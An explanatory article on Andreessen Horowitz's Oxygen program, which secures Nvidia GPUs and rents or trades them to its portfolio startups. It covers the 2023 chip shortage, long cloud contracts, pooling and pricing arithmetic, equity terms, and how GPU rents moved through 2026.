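# Oxygen: Andreessen Horowitz's program for supplying Nvidia GPUs to its startups

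## What Oxygen is and the chip shortage behind it

Oxygen is a program through which Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm, secures Nvidia AI chips and rents them to startups it has invested in. The firm offers the chips alongside cash in deals that give it equity in those startups. It set up the program in response to a chip shortage that was at its worst in 2023, when many young AI companies could rent computing power only by signing contracts that ran for years, if they could rent it at all. Public knowledge of Oxygen comes only from one unnamed person who spoke to a reporter in 2024, a16z's own statements since then, and remarks by a few startups that have used the chips.

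### Venture capital, training and inference

A venture capital firm raises money from large investors and uses it to buy shares in startups, which are then called its portfolio companies. Most of them will fail, but a few may grow enormously. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had around 550 portfolio companies in October 2024, according to *How GPU Access Helps Startups Be Agile* (Midha and Harris, 2024), the firm's own account of Oxygen. Several firms often want to invest in the same promising startup, so they compete by offering services as well as money. a16z has in-house teams that help its companies with marketing and recruiting, and it presents Oxygen as a similar service.

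The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many calculations at once. Engineers developed them for video games, but the same ability suits AI models. Nvidia's H100 was the most sought-after GPU in 2023. Startups usually rent GPUs rather than buy them, paying cloud companies by the GPU-hour (one chip for one hour). These companies include large ones called hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and newer firms that mainly rent out GPUs, such as CoreWeave and Lambda.

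An AI company needs this computing power, or compute, for two jobs. Training builds the model, and inference runs the finished model each time a user asks it for something. An a16z essay from April 2023 gave the rule of thumb that, for each token (a short piece of a word), inference takes about two arithmetic operations per model parameter and training takes about six. Most of the difference in total compute comes from the much larger amount of text processed in training. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, the essay estimated that a single request of about a thousand tokens takes 350 trillion operations, and that the whole training run takes roughly a billion times as many. One GPU would need decades to complete that training run. Companies therefore train on a cluster, which is many GPUs networked to work on one job, and a startup that wants to train a large model has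 to find hundreds or thousands of chips in one place at one time.

The two jobs also differ in how predictable their costs are. Midha put a three-month training run at the height of the shortage at around $20 million, a figure that would not change much once the run had begun. Generating one image might cost a tenth of a cent, but the total is hard to predict because nobody knows before launch how many images users will request.

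### The shortage of 2023

Anjney Midha, the a16z partner who led Oxygen, traced the shortage to bad forecasts. Data centers take six months to a year to build, so cloud companies must order well ahead of demand. They had planned for some growth in training. Then ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and became a mass consumer product, which needs inference on a scale that, by Midha's estimate, left every capacity forecast wrong by a factor of five to ten. OpenAI bought capacity wherever it could find it, rival laboratories hurried to catch up, and some of them paid what he called absurd rates to buy out contracts that clouds had already signed with others. (Midha dated OpenAI's buying to January 2022, almost certainly a slip for 2023, since ChatGPT did not yet exist.)

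With more customers than chips, cloud providers could choose whom to serve. They favored long contracts because their profit margins depend heavily on how much of the time their GPUs are occupied, and a three-year customer keeps them occupied for three years. Midha and Harris wrote that a startup now had to sign for three years to get the hourly price it could have had on a six-month contract a few months earlier, while the market rate for short-term capacity rose three- to fourfold between late 2020 and mid-2023. In the summer of 2023, one a16z portfolio company with a signed contract for a set number of GPUs still learned at the last minute that it would have to wait another three months, because a bigger customer had offered three times the price. Midha attributed this to market forces rather than a conspiracy.

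All of that comes from a firm explaining why its own program was needed, but other sources also reported the shortage. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2023 that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were all limiting customers' access to GPU servers. IT Brew's *Major cloud providers can’t keep up with demand for AI hardware* (2023) relayed more of that reporting, including an engineer at another venture firm, Root Ventures, saying that newcomers could get nothing without an existing contract or payment in advance. In August, *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023), a survey based largely on conversations with unnamed cloud executives, described Microsoft and Google as effectively out of capacity for anyone seeking hundreds or thousands of H100s, and Amazon as close to it. A New York Times report from the same month, published in the Deccan Herald as *The desperate hunt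 for AI boom’s most indispensable prize*, described waits of almost a year and said large companies got chips more easily because of their size and money.

The evidence for long contracts is nearly as strong. Pascal found startups signing three-year deals worth $10 million to $50 million. Eugene Cheah, who runs a company that sells inference, recalled in *$2 H100s* (October 2024) that providers pushed for commitments of three to five years, typically with at least half the money up front. The most telling evidence comes from a seller, Amazon's cloud business AWS (2023). When it began offering short reservations in October 2023, it acknowledged that customers were committing to large amounts of GPU capacity for long periods and then leaving it idle. The new reservations lasted one to 14 days and covered up to 512 H100s. They were useful for an experiment but far too short for a training run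 of several months.

Some suppliers offered easier terms for at least part of the year. a16z wrote in April 2023 that an H100 usually required a commitment of "more than a year", well short of three, and that small companies could get low prices from specialist clouds without promising to spend much. But IT Brew reported that same month that three of these specialists, Lambda Labs, RunPod and Crusoe, were already close to full.

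Midha's figure for the price increase, "three to four times," is the least certain part of the account, and only a16z supports it. Clouds began to offer H100s only in March 2023, so any price from late 2020 must be for an older chip. Some of the increase would then reflect a better product, since Pascal put the H100 at about 2.3 times the training speed of its predecessor, the A100. Other estimates of the increase are lower. The venture firm SignalFire, summarizing a panel with Nvidia and two computing companies, wrote that GPUs had doubled in price since 2020 (*The AI compute shortage explained by Nvidia, Crusoe, & MosaicML* (2023)). Cheah reports that H100 rents rose about 70 percent during 2023, from about $4.70 an hour to more than $8. These estimates don't measure quite the same thing, but prices clearly rose a lot.

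Outsiders also cannot check the story of the displaced startup, because Midha named neither the company nor the cloud provider. Mint's *The AI Boom Runs on Chips but Their Supply Trails Demand* (2023), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a similar case in which startups seeking computing capacity from Oracle suddenly learned that Elon Musk had bought much of the spare capacity for his new company, X.AI. That case supports the general point about large customers, but it does not show a cloud provider setting aside a signed contract.

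Charlie Boyle, who ran Nvidia's server line, had a different explanation for the shortage. He said that the company was "building plenty" and that much of the trouble at cloud providers came from capacity they had already sold (VentureBeat's *Nvidia GPU shortage is top gossip of Silicon Valley*). Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, and Pascal did find a production bottleneck at the stage where the chipmaker TSMC packages the finished silicon. But the SignalFire panel agreed with Boyle that the chips existed and were tied up in other customers' contracts. If that is right, a buyer rich enough to sign the same kind of contract could get chips and pass them on in smaller allotments, which is roughly what a16z set out to do.

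### What a three-year contract does to a startup

Suppose a startup needs 1,000 GPUs at $2.50 per GPU-hour. This illustrative price is close to the $2.35 that SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported for one-year H100 contracts in March 2026, and well below what H100s cost in 2023.

| Contract | Hours per GPU | Cost of 1,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 4,380 | $10.95 million |
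| Three years | 26,280 | $65.7 million |

The hourly price is the same in both rows, but the startup owes six times as much under the larger contract. At $4.70 an hour, which Cheah gives as the starting rate for an H100, the three-year contract would cost about $123.5 million.

Midha and Harris named three ways this hurt young companies. The most obvious was that founders had to promise more money than they had raised, or even planned to raise in the following year. According to a16z, "many companies" were already spending over 80 percent of their total capital on compute.

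Founders also had to guess their future demand. Normally a startup would rent chips for six months, train its model, release it, and then see when and where demand peaked and how long users queued after a new feature. Only then would it buy capacity for inference. Under a three-year contract, it had to buy everything at the start. In the example above, $54.75 million of the $65.7 million pays for the thirty months after training ends, when the company may have many users or none. The startup was also committed to one chip. By October 2024 Nvidia had announced the Blackwell generation, whose B200 Midha described as two and a half times as powerful as the H100, and companies with long H100 commitments were nervous about competitors who had waited. He acknowledged that a startup with a popular product could move its old H100s to inference. Cheah adds that many companies resold the hours they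 no longer needed, though at falling prices.

The third harm concerns valuation, the price that investors put on the whole company. When a startup issues new shares to raise money, its existing owners end up with a smaller percentage. This dilution equals the sum raised divided by the company's value after the investment, so a startup that raises $15 million at a value of $60 million gives up 25 percent. If it must raise a further $54.75 million to cover the longer contract, and its founders still want to give up no more than 25 percent, investors have to value the company at $279 million, though nothing about its business has changed. Midha complained that startups were trying to raise at higher valuations than they should have. Founders have reason to worry about this because they will have to justify the valuation at the next round, as do investors, who pay the inflated price.

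### A service to small companies or a way to win deals

a16z's stated reason for Oxygen is bulk buying. Clouds give better prices, shorter terms and a wider choice of chips to customers who buy a lot. A startup with a dozen employees buys little, but a firm with hundreds of portfolio companies can approach a cloud as a large customer and pass the terms on. Midha and Harris argued that the clouds gain as well, since a supplier that hosts a promising company's training has a good chance of selling it inference later, and for the most successful companies inference will be the larger bill. Midha expected the need to outlast the crunch, on the ground that bigger customers will always get better treatment.

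Kate Clark's report for The Information in July 2024 had described the same chips as a new tool "for winning deals in hot AI startups". The two descriptions are compatible, since founders who badly need GPUs have a reason to take money from a firm that can supply them. Midha later told Mascarenhas (2025), in *Andreessen Horowitz’s Midha on Its Compute Cluster*, that the program was one of the ways the firm was winning deals. Another investor, Index Ventures, had arranged with Oracle in August 2023 to give its youngest companies GPUs at no cost, according to the Deccan Herald article.

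The accounts do differ on whom the program is for. In 2024 Midha spoke of helping "the little folks". A year later he told Mascarenhas that a company needing 50 or 60 GPUs could easily find them elsewhere, and that his job was to supply the world's best frontier model developers, who might want more than 2,000 for a single training run. Those developers are startups, but they are not typical of the firm's portfolio of 550.

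### How the program became public

a16z did not announce Oxygen. Clark's report relied on one person who had discussed the initiative with the firm's partners, and who said that it had already secured thousands of chips and planned to go beyond 20,000. When the Canadian news outlet The Logic followed up on July 9, 2024, a16z did not respond to its request for comment (Hemmadi (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz assembling AI chip stack*). By then the worst of the shortage had passed: Cheah puts H100 rents at about $2.85 an hour at the start of that year.

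The firm confirmed the program on Wednesday, October 23, 2024, when it published a podcast with Midha and a written account drawn from it. TechCrunch's *Andreessen Horowitz helps founders meet compute needs with ‘Oxygen’ private GPU cluster* (2024) noted that this was the first time a16z had acknowledged the program. Midha led it with Guido Appenzeller, another partner on the firm's infrastructure team. Midha had joined the firm recently. Casado (2023) announced his appointment in *Anjney Midha* in July 2023, in the middle of the chip shortage. Before that, Midha had worked at the chat company Discord and had been an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, whose founders he advised on compute. The name came from a founder a16z had backed, who told the firm "I can't breathe" without that kind of compute on the first day.

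## How a16z obtained the chips, shared them and charged for them

a16z confirmed in October 2024 that Oxygen existed, but its written account did not include the number of chips, any supplier's name or the prices. Most of the details come from the unnamed person quoted in July 2024 and from Midha, who gave a long interview to The Information in September 2025 and described the program's design again on a podcast in 2026.

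### How many chips a16z had

In its first report, The Information said a16z had "thousands" of GPUs and planned to have more than 20,000, about as many as Elon Musk said his company xAI was using to train its Grok model. In the 2025 interview, Mascarenhas told Midha that her publication had last reported a cluster "close to 20,000 chips", although her own introduction described that figure as a plan. Midha said he could not comment on the count, "but it's several thousands". No public source confirms that a16z ever had 20,000 GPUs in use.

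Taken literally, his answer makes the program about the same size as in the first report, fourteen months earlier. He may have been speaking loosely, since he had just declined to give a figure, and he did say that Oxygen had grown well beyond one cluster. He explained that the firm originally planned to get a single cluster and divide it among several companies. Demand then grew so much that the firm had to procure several clusters, in different places and of different types, because no two frontier laboratories need the same kind of data center. The additional sites do not necessarily mean that the program had many more chips.

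The count affects how a16z compares with other investors. DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, wrote in *AI Investors Hoard GPU Power* (2024) that a16z had the largest known stock of GPUs for venture-funded startups. The only rival it gave a count for was investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross's Andromeda Cluster, which had more than 4,000. a16z would have had almost five times as many if it had 20,000 GPUs, but might have had about the same number if it had "several thousands".

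The cost varies just as widely. At the illustrative price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, 20,000 GPUs cost $438 million a year to rent, and 5,000 cost about $110 million. The $1.25 billion infrastructure fund that a16z raised in April 2024 does not narrow this range, because that fund is for buying shares in infrastructure startups rather than paying for GPUs. In a second article on the day of the first report, Clark mentioned that a16z had raised two funds for AI, but The Information presented them as a signal to founders of the firm's interest, not as the source of money for chips.

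A few thousand GPUs could matter a great deal to some startups. Mascarenhas (2025), in *Ben Horowitz Hires His ‘Jensen’; Vercel Starts a Venture Fund*, reported that Horowitz, a co-founder of a16z, thinks only a small subset of AI companies need massive compute contracts. Horowitz named Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, both in the firm's portfolio, and added that many other startups still need help getting chips. A stock of 5,000 GPUs could host two training runs of just over 2,000 each at once, leaving fewer than 1,000 for other startups.

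### Whether a16z bought the chips or rented them

Early reports did not make clear whether a16z had bought the GPUs or rented them from a cloud company, and later descriptions have only partly cleared this up. A buyer pays once and still has the chips when newer models come out, while a renter owes an hourly price until the contract ends.

| Date | Source | Description of the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
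| July 2024 | The Information | a16z had "secured its own GPU clusters" |
| July 2024 | Hemmadi | a16z had "acquired" thousands of chips |
| 2024 | *AI Investors Hoard GPU Power* | Unclear whether a16z had bought GPUs or was paying a cloud provider |
| October 2024 | Midha and Harris | a16z worked with "cloud partners" and "compute partners" |
| September 2025 | Mascarenhas | The clusters included chips "rented and bought from different cloud providers" |

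The October 2024 wording suggests that a16z rented at least some of the chips, because a cloud company that hopes to sell a startup more computing later presumably still runs the machines. The 2025 description is the most specific, but it is Mascarenhas's own summary, and in the interview itself Midha said only that the firm had to "procure" clusters. The description is also a little odd, since cloud companies normally sell hours of use and keep the hardware. "Bought" could mean that a16z owns some GPUs that a cloud company houses for it, or that it paid for a block of capacity in advance. Several reports use the phrase "private cluster", but a customer can also rent a cluster that nobody else uses. Most likely, a16z rented at least some of the chips and may have owned others, in unknown proportions.

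According to Midha and Harris, a cloud company would give a16z good terms because it could later sell inference to the firm's startups, even though they wanted short contracts and larger customers were offering long ones. A startup that trains its model in a particular data center already has its data and software there, so it has some reason to stay when it starts serving users. This gives the cloud company a commercial advantage, but no legal right to the startup's business. Midha called it "a really good shot" and did not say that startups had to promise anything.

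By his own cost figures, inference quickly outgrows training only for a startup with a very popular product. At $20 million for a training run and a tenth of a cent per image, an image startup would have to generate 20 billion images before its inference bill matched its training bill. That takes about five and a half years at 10 million images a day, and less than seven months at 100 million a day. The cloud companies were therefore betting heavily on their customers' success. A cloud company cannot easily tell in advance which startups will succeed, so it may value an introduction from an investor whose business is picking them.

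### How several startups could share one pool

A startup may need a few hundred GPUs for experiments and for serving its first users, then thousands for a training run, then a few hundred again. If it signs a long contract sized for the peak, much of the capacity goes unused. Midha was still describing this problem to Bloomberg (2026).

Midha explained his remedy in an interview for Latent Space's *The Professor of Outputmaxxing* (2026), where he was mainly describing AMP, a compute company he has since founded. Each customer is guaranteed a base load of compute at all times and can use more at short notice. He said this was "roughly the design" of Oxygen. He compared it to early electricity grids, where a steel factory that needed extra power at night and a shoe mill that needed it by day could share generators instead of each keeping its own and running it at half capacity.

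Suppose three startups each need 500 GPUs normally and 2,000 during a training run. If each reserves enough for its own peak, together they reserve 6,000. If they pool their chips and never train at the same time, 3,000 are enough: 2,000 for the startup that is training and 500 for each of the others. If two train at once, the three need 4,500. In a pool of 3,000, one of the two would have to wait, or make do with its usual 500 until the other finished.

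The table adds two assumptions, that each startup trains for three months a year and that a GPU-hour costs $2.50. All the figures are illustrative.

| Arrangement | GPUs reserved | Cost per year | Average share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each startup reserves its own peak | 6,000 | $131.4 million | 44% |
| Pool sized for one peak at a time | 3,000 | $65.7 million | 88% |
| Pool sized for two peaks at once | 4,500 | $98.6 million | 58% |

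The smaller pool halves the bill only if somebody schedules the training runs so that they don't overlap. If *n* startups each train for a fraction *a* of a repeating yearly cycle and choose their starting dates at random, the probability that no two runs overlap is (1 − *na*)^(*n* − 1). For three startups that each train for a quarter of the year, this is (1/4)², or one in 16. Real startups may overlap even more often, because they may all want to train when a new chip arrives or a competitor releases a better model, whereas the steel factory and the shoe mill needed power at different times for unrelated reasons.

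A pool therefore needs a rule for who goes first. Midha described one that Google used for its internal teams. Each team had credits to bid on its jobs, and a job with a bid of ten credits could interrupt one with a bid of five. His interviewer, swyx, raised the criticism that a company sometimes needs a central decision to put everything behind one project, and that bidding among teams had led Google to miss the opportunity that became GPT. Midha did not say that Oxygen used credits, and he did not explain how it chose between two startups that wanted the same chips.

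Location also limits pooling, because a large training run generally needs its GPUs in one place. Two sites with 1,500 chips each cannot give one startup 2,000 for a single run. Oxygen's expansion into several clusters of different types would have let a16z match chips more closely to each company's needs, but would have made them harder to share.

There is little evidence that Oxygen worked this way. Midha made the comparison in 2026, while promoting a new company built on the same idea. In 2024, he and Harris described bulk buying and shorter contracts but did not mention base loads or peaks. His 2025 remark about portioning out one cluster fits the later description, so the startups probably shared capacity to some extent. It is not known how much their use could rise and fall, or how often one of them had to wait.

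### What the startups paid

The July 2024 reports differ on the terms. The Information wrote that a16z was renting the chips to its portfolio companies. The Verge wrote in a short note, *a16z is trying to keep AI alive with Oxygen initiative*, that the firm was giving them out in exchange for equity. DeepLearning.AI described access either at below-market rates or in exchange for equity, while The Rundown AI's *a16z's 20,000 AI chip stash* described startups both renting at below-market rates and giving equity in return. The last three accounts all retell The Information's report, so they are not independent evidence for any version.

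a16z's own description was not much clearer. Midha and Harris wrote that the program offered "prices they can't get anywhere else", and also that it reset compute to "rational, normal market rates". Both can be true if the market has two prices. A large customer's normal rate may be well below anything that a startup could get by itself, particularly for a short contract. "Below-market" would then mean below the startup's market, and a16z would not necessarily be subsidizing anyone.

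By September 2025 the terms looked more like a package. Mascarenhas wrote that a16z offered startups servers alongside cash in exchange for equity, but also that it rented the chips to them. Both could be true, since a startup could sell shares to a16z for cash and then spend some of the cash on a16z's GPUs. When she suggested to Midha that he also got equity in exchange for GPUs, he said that founders got "capital, compute, and a co-founder" from him, and that he wanted meaningful ownership in return. He did not give a separate price for the chips.

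He used "meaningful" to mean 20 to 25 percent of the company. Mascarenhas noted that many large early-stage firms aim for similar stakes, although some investors accept less to get into a popular AI deal. So the target alone does not show that a16z took extra shares in exchange for the chips. It may have used the chips to get its usual stake in companies that could have negotiated better terms.

Midha's main example was Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models founded by former employees of Stability AI. It was the only new company in which he led an investment in 2024. He said a16z had invested around $120 million across the company's first two funding rounds, the seed and Series A, and had received what he called co-founder-level ownership for "that and giving them compute". His wording suggests the compute came on top of the $120 million, but he did not say what it was worth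 or whether Black Forest Labs also paid rent for it.

Some other investors appeared to ask for less in return. According to *AI Investors Hoard GPU Power*, Friedman and Gross offered their cluster to portfolio companies at below-market rates. Microsoft, like Index Ventures, charged nothing, and gave access to startups backed by its venture fund M12 or by the startup accelerator Y Combinator. An investor that gives away GPU time may still hold shares in the startup, so the price of those shares matters as much as the price of the computing.

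### How a discount affects ownership

For example, a startup valued at $100 million before it raises money might need compute that costs $20 million at full price. To raise $20 million, it would sell 20/120 of the company, or 16.7 percent. If it could get the same compute for $12 million, it would sell 12/112, or 10.7 percent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has published the size of Oxygen's discount.

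| How the startup pays for the compute | Value of shares sold | Stake sold |
|---|---|---|
| Raises cash and pays the full price | $20 million | 16.7% |
| Raises cash and pays a discounted price | $12 million | 10.7% |
| Gives shares for compute valued at the full price | $20 million | 16.7% |

A startup that pays for compute in shares at full market value gives up as much as one that raises cash and rents the chips elsewhere. It saves nothing, but it gains access to chips, which may be worth a lot if no cloud company will serve it. If a16z had obtained compute with a market value of $20 million for $12 million, it would receive $20 million in shares and keep the bulk discount. The startup saves money only if a16z uses the lower price to work out how many shares to take.

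If a16z insists on owning a fixed share of a startup, discounted compute gives the founders more cash to spend but doesn't reduce their dilution. To own 25 percent of the same startup, a16z has to put in $33.3 million of cash and compute together, whatever the compute costs. The startup gets $13.3 million in cash if the compute is counted at $20 million, and $21.3 million if it is counted at $12 million. Midha and Harris wrote that Oxygen let founders "raise less", which should leave them with more of their company, but in this case the founders raise the same total and keep the same share.

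Midha told Mascarenhas that the program had saved portfolio companies "hundreds of millions of dollars". The claim is unaudited, and he did not explain how he calculated it. Such a sum is hard to reach through lower hourly prices alone. If startups had used 5,000 GPUs around the clock for two years, a saving of $200 million would come to about $2.28 per GPU-hour. Cheah put the market rate for an H100 at about $2.85 an hour at the start of 2024, so a16z would have had to discount that rate by about 80 percent.

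The sum is easier to reach if Midha was counting contracts that startups avoided. In the earlier example of 1,000 GPUs, a startup commits to spending $54.75 million less under the six-month contract than under the three-year one, so four such startups would commit to $219 million less. The smaller commitment may be the greater benefit for a young company. But it saves the company money only to the extent that the chips would have sat idle, since the longer contract would have provided another thirty months of computing.

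## What a16z risked by committing to chips

Oxygen spared startups a three-year contract, but the cloud companies still needed a reason to set chips aside. If a16z signed longer contracts than its startups did, it had to keep paying for chips they no longer wanted. If the cloud companies accepted short terms instead, they carried that risk. Midha and Harris wrote that founders "take on less long-term risk" but didn't say who took it on instead, and a16z has never published the length of its own contracts.

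### How a commitment loses money

A thousand GPUs running around the clock provide 8.76 million GPU-hours a year. Whoever holds the commitment loses $8.76 million a year for every dollar the committed hourly cost is above the market price, and idle hours add to the loss. If *c* is the committed cost per hour, *p* the price users pay per hour, and *u* the share of hours they pay for, the yearly profit or loss on 1,000 GPUs is 8.76 million × (*up* − *c*).

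Suppose 1,000 chips each cost the holder $2.50 an hour and rent for the same price. The holder breaks even if every hour is rented. If the market price falls to $2.00, the holder loses $4.38 million a year. If the price holds but a quarter of the hours go unrented, the annual loss is $5.48 million. If both happen, it is $8.76 million.

a16z loses money when its chips sit unused between rentals, or when a startup renting them fails. A startup that rents chips and leaves them idle still owes a16z the rent. Midha's later company, AMP, estimates that independent AI labs leave 30 to 40 percent of their computing capacity unused, according to Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash*. AMP sells a remedy for this, so it has an interest in a high number.

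Short contracts make those gaps more likely when market rents fall, because a startup can leave after six months and rent more cheaply elsewhere. If rents rise, the startup will want to stay at the old price. A firm that commits to chips for three years and rents them out for six months at a time therefore bears most of the loss when rents fall, and gains when they rise only if it charges its own portfolio companies more. a16z had one partial hedge, its shares in companies that benefit from cheap computing.

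Unlike a renter, a buyer owes nothing after the purchase, but it holds a machine whose resale value depends on future rents. Better chips can reduce what a working GPU earns, and this is a bigger danger than physical wear. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites a research cluster that replaced its H100s at a rate of 0.82 percent a year, and notes that Google kept renting out one older Nvidia chip until nine years after its launch. Since a16z probably rented at least some of its GPUs, it may have faced both a renter's and a buyer's risks.

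### Sequoia's objection

David Cahn, a partner at the rival venture firm Sequoia Capital, warned in *AI’s $200B Question* in September 2023 that GPU capacity was "getting overbuilt", at a time when startups could hardly find any. In June 2024, he wrote in *AI’s $600B Question* that the shortage had peaked in late 2023 and that most people he spoke to could now get GPUs fairly easily.

Cahn mainly argued that competition would make it hard to recover the money spent on chips. The owner of the only railroad between two cities can keep prices high because a rival is unlikely to build another beside it. GPU computing is closer to a commodity sold by the hour, and new cloud companies kept entering the market. He expected them to push prices down toward the cost of running the machines, as airlines tend to do.

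New chips would make this worse. Nvidia had announced the B100, a Blackwell chip that Cahn described as 2.5 times as powerful as the H100 for 25 percent more money, so the same work would cost half as much. If rents followed those proportions and an H100 rented for $2.50 an hour, a B100 would rent for about $3.13, and the H100's rent would have to fall to $1.25 to compete. Anyone still paying $2.50 each for 1,000 H100s would lose about $11 million a year. Cahn thought buyers were overestimating what an H100 would be worth three or four years later. He expected this to hurt mainly investors and to help founders by making computing cheaper.

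The essay appeared a few weeks before the first report on Oxygen and does not mention a16z. On the day of that report, The Information contrasted the two firms, reasoning that a16z would not be stockpiling GPUs if it expected the bottleneck to ease soon. *AI Investors Hoard GPU Power* then presented Cahn's argument as a warning to venture funds that hold chips. That is fair, but Cahn was writing about spending across the whole industry. He also expected the B100 to set off "yet another supply shortage" later in 2024, which gave some support to anyone who had already secured access to new chips.

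a16z also had more use for a cluster than Sequoia did, because it was putting tens of millions of dollars into companies that train their own models, while Sequoia made smaller investments. By The Information's count, a16z had led 19 generative AI deals worth about $1.3 billion over two years, and Sequoia had led roughly two dozen worth $400 million. The average a16z deal was about four times as large.

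a16z never answered Cahn directly. The nearest thing to a reply is the argument that Midha and Harris made that October: cloud companies had become better at forecasting demand, but a small buyer would still need help to get a big buyer's terms. This doesn't dispute that rents would fall. A program can get startups better terms and still lose money on its chips. Midha even shared part of Cahn's concern, since he described companies with long H100 commitments as nervous about Blackwell, and called paying for idle inference capacity "just wasting money".

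### What happened to rents

The contract prices in the table come from SemiAnalysis, the research firm with the longest public record of H100 rents. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the range covering the middle half of one-year contracts. The last two columns compare the midpoint of each range with the price under a hypothetical older lease for 1,000 GPUs, signed at the midpoint in late 2023 ($2.98) or late 2024 ($2.00). A real three-year lease might have cost less per hour.

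| Period | One-year H100 contract, per GPU-hour | Lease from late 2023, yearly gain or loss | Lease from late 2024, yearly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | 0 | – |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | −$5.5 million | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | −$8.6 million | 0 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | −$11.2 million | −$2.6 million |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | −$5.1 million | +$3.5 million |

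The 2023 prices are much lower than the $4.70 to $8 that Cheah reported for that year, probably because the type of rental differs. SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite price that mixes short rentals with contracts and gives extra weight to hyperscalers, which was $6.62 in the second half of 2023. A customer who could sign for a year paid less than half of that.

In late 2023, a firm that already held chips was in a strong position, whatever it had paid for them, because many startups could not get any. Prices then fell, consistent with Cahn's argument. Between late 2023 and October 2025, one-year rents fell by 43 percent and the composite fell by 57 percent. At the low point, a 2023 lease on 5,000 GPUs would have cost about $56 million a year more than the market rate, and one on 20,000 GPUs about $224 million more.

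a16z's claim that small buyers always need help also weakened during this period, since by September 2025 Midha himself thought small orders were easy to fill elsewhere.

Rents then rose again as demand for inference grew faster than the supply of new chips, SemiAnalysis reported in March 2026. Most people in the market had expected H100 prices to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. Image and video generators and AI agents that work through long tasks needed more computing, while a steep rise in memory prices made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned projects. By March even 64 H100s or H200s were hard to find, and some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis has a stake in this market because it sells market data and helps arrange some of these rentals, but other price records also show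 a rise.

By April 2026, a one-year H100 contract cost slightly more than it had when Cahn published his second essay. Almost two years had passed and the better chips he was counting on had arrived, but his forecast had not come true. He was predicting the H100's value after three or four years, so he could still be right in 2027 or 2028.

Blackwell rents rose even more sharply. The venture capitalist Tunguz reported in April 2026 that the B200 had gone from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95, a rise of 114 percent in six weeks. That rise was on one index, run by a company called Ornn, and it began from a low price, about that of a one-year H100 contract in March. SemiAnalysis' B200 index stood at $3.68 in April. Tunguz's figures imply that the older H200 also rose, from $2.03 to $3.15, despite the arrival of a better chip.

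Midha's warning about Blackwell was partly about speed, so a recovery in rents does not resolve it. On SemiAnalysis' composite indexes, a B200 rented for about 30 percent more than an H100 in spring 2026. If it really was two and a half times as powerful, a startup with H100s was paying nearly twice as much for the same amount of training. The startup could rent out its H100s at a good price, but a competitor with B200s would finish its model sooner.

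Rental prices stayed high into the autumn. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rentals from neoclouds, the newer GPU rental companies, stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports a median advertised price of $5.45 in November for the newest group of chips, which includes the B200, up from $2.12 two years earlier. Part of that increase comes from changes in which chips were on offer. a16z seemed confident. *Charts of the Week* (Sternstein, 2026), posted on the firm's site on October 23, included the line "GPUs, Still Not Obsolete".

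Within weeks the market weakened. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in late November. Michael Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI*, a newsletter post, that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents by roughly 30 percent. In December, brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to and no longer needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

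Another risk is that startups may be unable to pay. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that the prices AI companies charge per token had plunged during 2026 while GPU rents rose. A startup facing both may give up its chips early or default on the rent, and either would leave the firm behind the lease with unused GPU hours.

The price record supports a16z's position in late 2023 and for most of 2026, and Cahn's in between and perhaps again now. It doesn't show whether Oxygen made or lost money, because that depends on what a16z paid, when it signed, for how long, and how many of the GPU hours were used, none of which is public. The firm might also have accepted a loss on the chips if supplying them helped it win shares in a company that later became very valuable.

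### How other investors carried the risk

Index Ventures chose a simpler arrangement, agreeing to pay Oracle for the H100s and A100s that its companies used for free, according to *AI Investors Hoard GPU Power*. In the formula above, *p* is zero, so Index would recover none of what it spent on chips. But it knew the amount in advance, and falling rents couldn't increase it. At $2.50 an hour, 100 GPUs would cost $2.19 million a year, which a venture firm can treat as a marketing expense. Giving away 5,000 would cost 50 times as much, so a firm that wants to supply large training runs has a strong reason to charge for them.

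Microsoft was in a different position because the free GPUs it offered to M12 and Y Combinator startups were on its own cloud, Azure. This cost it little beyond electricity when it had chips to spare, but during a shortage it gave up the rent another customer would have paid. Microsoft could also rent an unwanted chip to one of its many other customers, which a venture firm with a few dozen possible customers cannot easily do. The startup program was also tiny compared with its other purchases from Nvidia. Cahn estimated that Microsoft accounted for about 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter.

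a16z has since backed companies that place the risk elsewhere. Raghuram and Xu (2026), in *Investing in Volta*, explained in August that lenders want five-year contracts from creditworthy customers, while most startups are "funded 18 months at a time". Volta, a cloud company, raises the debt and arranges the guarantees itself, so that outside lenders and investors carry much of the commitment. The firm's crypto arm has invested in Ornn, the company behind the B200 index that doubled. Ornn offers futures, which let the holder of a cluster fix a rental price in advance, and protection against a fall in the chips' resale value. a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* described these as tools that the market for computing "has long lacked", which suggests that a16z had few ways to insure itself when it first committed to chips for Oxygen.

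## What power an investor gains by allocating scarce compute

Supplying scarce chips can give a venture firm influence that money alone would not. The firm could win deals, choose which startups train large models and which have to wait, learn what each startup is planning, and make startups reluctant to leave. There is direct evidence that a16z won deals by offering chips, and Midha's remarks suggest that he decided who got them. The other two claims, that a16z learned startups' plans from their orders and made it harder for them to leave, are inferences drawn mostly from how cloud companies deal with the AI developers they fund.

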